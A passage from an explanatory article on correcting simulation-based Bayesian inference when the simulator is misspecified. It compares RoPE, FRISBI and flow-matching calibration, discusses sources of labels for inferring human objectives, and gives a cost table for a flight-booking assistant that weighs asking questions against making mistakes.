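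The transport step alone did as well as the full method on three tasks, so Wehenkel and colleagues recommend trying it before using labels for training. It would fail for reversed choices, because it would match travellers who book cheap flights with simulated travellers who want them. The uncorrected network did best on the epidemic task. But an uncorrected network was badly overconfident in the learned-error comparison, which used the same benchmark, so such results can depend on how researchers set up the network and its summaries.

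RoPE assumes that a real record contains no information about θ beyond what its simulated counterpart contains. If the simulator ignores legroom, RoPE cannot infer how much a traveller values it, even if their real bookings make this obvious. RoPE also gives every simulated record the same total weight, which forces the average posterior to equal the prior. Domain adaptation has the same weakness. A second version of RoPE relaxes the equal-weight constraint and can discard some simulated records.

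Another drawback is that RoPE needs a batch of people, and one person's posterior depends on who else is in it. Senouf and colleagues remove this dependence in FRISBI, which trains the summary network on labelled and unlabelled records together and no longer requires simulated records to have equal weight. A new person's corrected posterior is an average of the simulated records' posteriors, each weighted in proportion to exp(−d²/γ), where d is the distance between the person's summary and the record's. Suppose there are two simulated records, one with a 99.9% posterior for "cheap" and one with 0.1%, and a traveller's squared distances from them are 0.1 and 1.1. The traveller's corrected posterior for "cheap" is 88% with γ = 0.5 and 55% with γ = 5. Another network learns to return these averages in one pass.

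With 10 to 1,000 labels, FRISBI was generally more accurate than a version of RoPE that handles one new case at a time, and with many labels it matched or beat full RoPE. On hospital data, it used 200 labelled blood-pressure recordings to estimate heart rate and the volume of blood the heart pumps, and it was the most accurate method, though slightly overconfident. It had no clear advantage over simpler methods on tasks where the simulator was nearly right.

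*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids RoPE's assumption about information. It trains two networks with flow matching, which CogFormer uses to turn noise into posterior draws. The first network turns a real record into one that the simulator might have produced, and the original network computes a posterior for it. The second moves draws from that posterior towards the true parameters in the labelled data, using the real record again, so it can recover information that the simulator ignores. On two synthetic tasks and the two tunnels, with 10 to 1,000 labels, the method was generally closer to the true distribution than RoPE. Ruhlmann and colleagues suggest that RoPE's regularisation pulls its posteriors towards the prior. That would explain why, on one task, RoPE's rank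 histograms looked better than the new method's with few labels but did not improve with more.

### Where labels for human objectives could come from

These tests of RoPE and its successors involved devices, simulations and blood pressure rather than people's choices. Wu and colleagues applied noisy training to perceptual experiments, which is closer to inferring human objectives, but those experiments measured how people decide rather than what they want.

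Assigning goals to people is the easiest way to get labels, and a study the size of Zhou and colleagues' customer-service experiment could supply more than the 200 in the hospital task. But the labelled people need to resemble those the system will serve, both in what they want and in how they pursue it. Labels could also come from choices made under better conditions. For example, a business traveller's private bookings, which no employer restricts, could label their work bookings if they want the same things on both kinds of trip.

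The simplest method is to ask people what they want, but errors in their answers limit what can be learned from the labels. If one traveller in ten gives the wrong answer, a perfect network agrees with 89.3% of the labels. A network has the same accuracy when every label is right but employers' rules reverse the choices of one traveller in ten, so agreement with the labels alone can't distinguish the two cases. Senouf and colleagues tested noisy labels in the light tunnel, with errors of up to 10% of the parameter's range. High noise degraded FRISBI's results more than full RoPE's, but the difference shrank with 200 labels. More labels of the same quality would not remove a different kind of error, in which people confidently state a false preference.

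### Whether a wider posterior is useful

Most of these repairs widen the posterior, and a wide posterior can be calibrated yet useless. A network that always returns the prior is the extreme case. One reply is that caution costs less than a confident mistake when a system acts on the posterior. The flight example shows when this is true. As before, a wrong booking costs 100 dollars, and real travellers follow their objective in 70% of choices. The table gives the average cost per traveller of questions and mistakes together:

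| Posterior the assistant uses | Question costs 5 dollars | Question costs 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (assumes 90% reliability) | 5.28 | 16.31 |
| Correct (assumes 70%) | 4.39 | 11.90 |
| Always the prior | 5.00 | 20.00 |

The useless posterior is the worst of the three when questions are expensive, but it beats the overconfident one when they are cheap, because the assistant then asks everyone. The case for caution is much stronger if travellers follow an employer's unrelated preference. With questions at 5 dollars each, the overconfident assistant then costs about 30 dollars per traveller, while asking everyone still costs only 5. If the original simulator was right, though, asking everyone wastes money, as in the earlier cost comparison.
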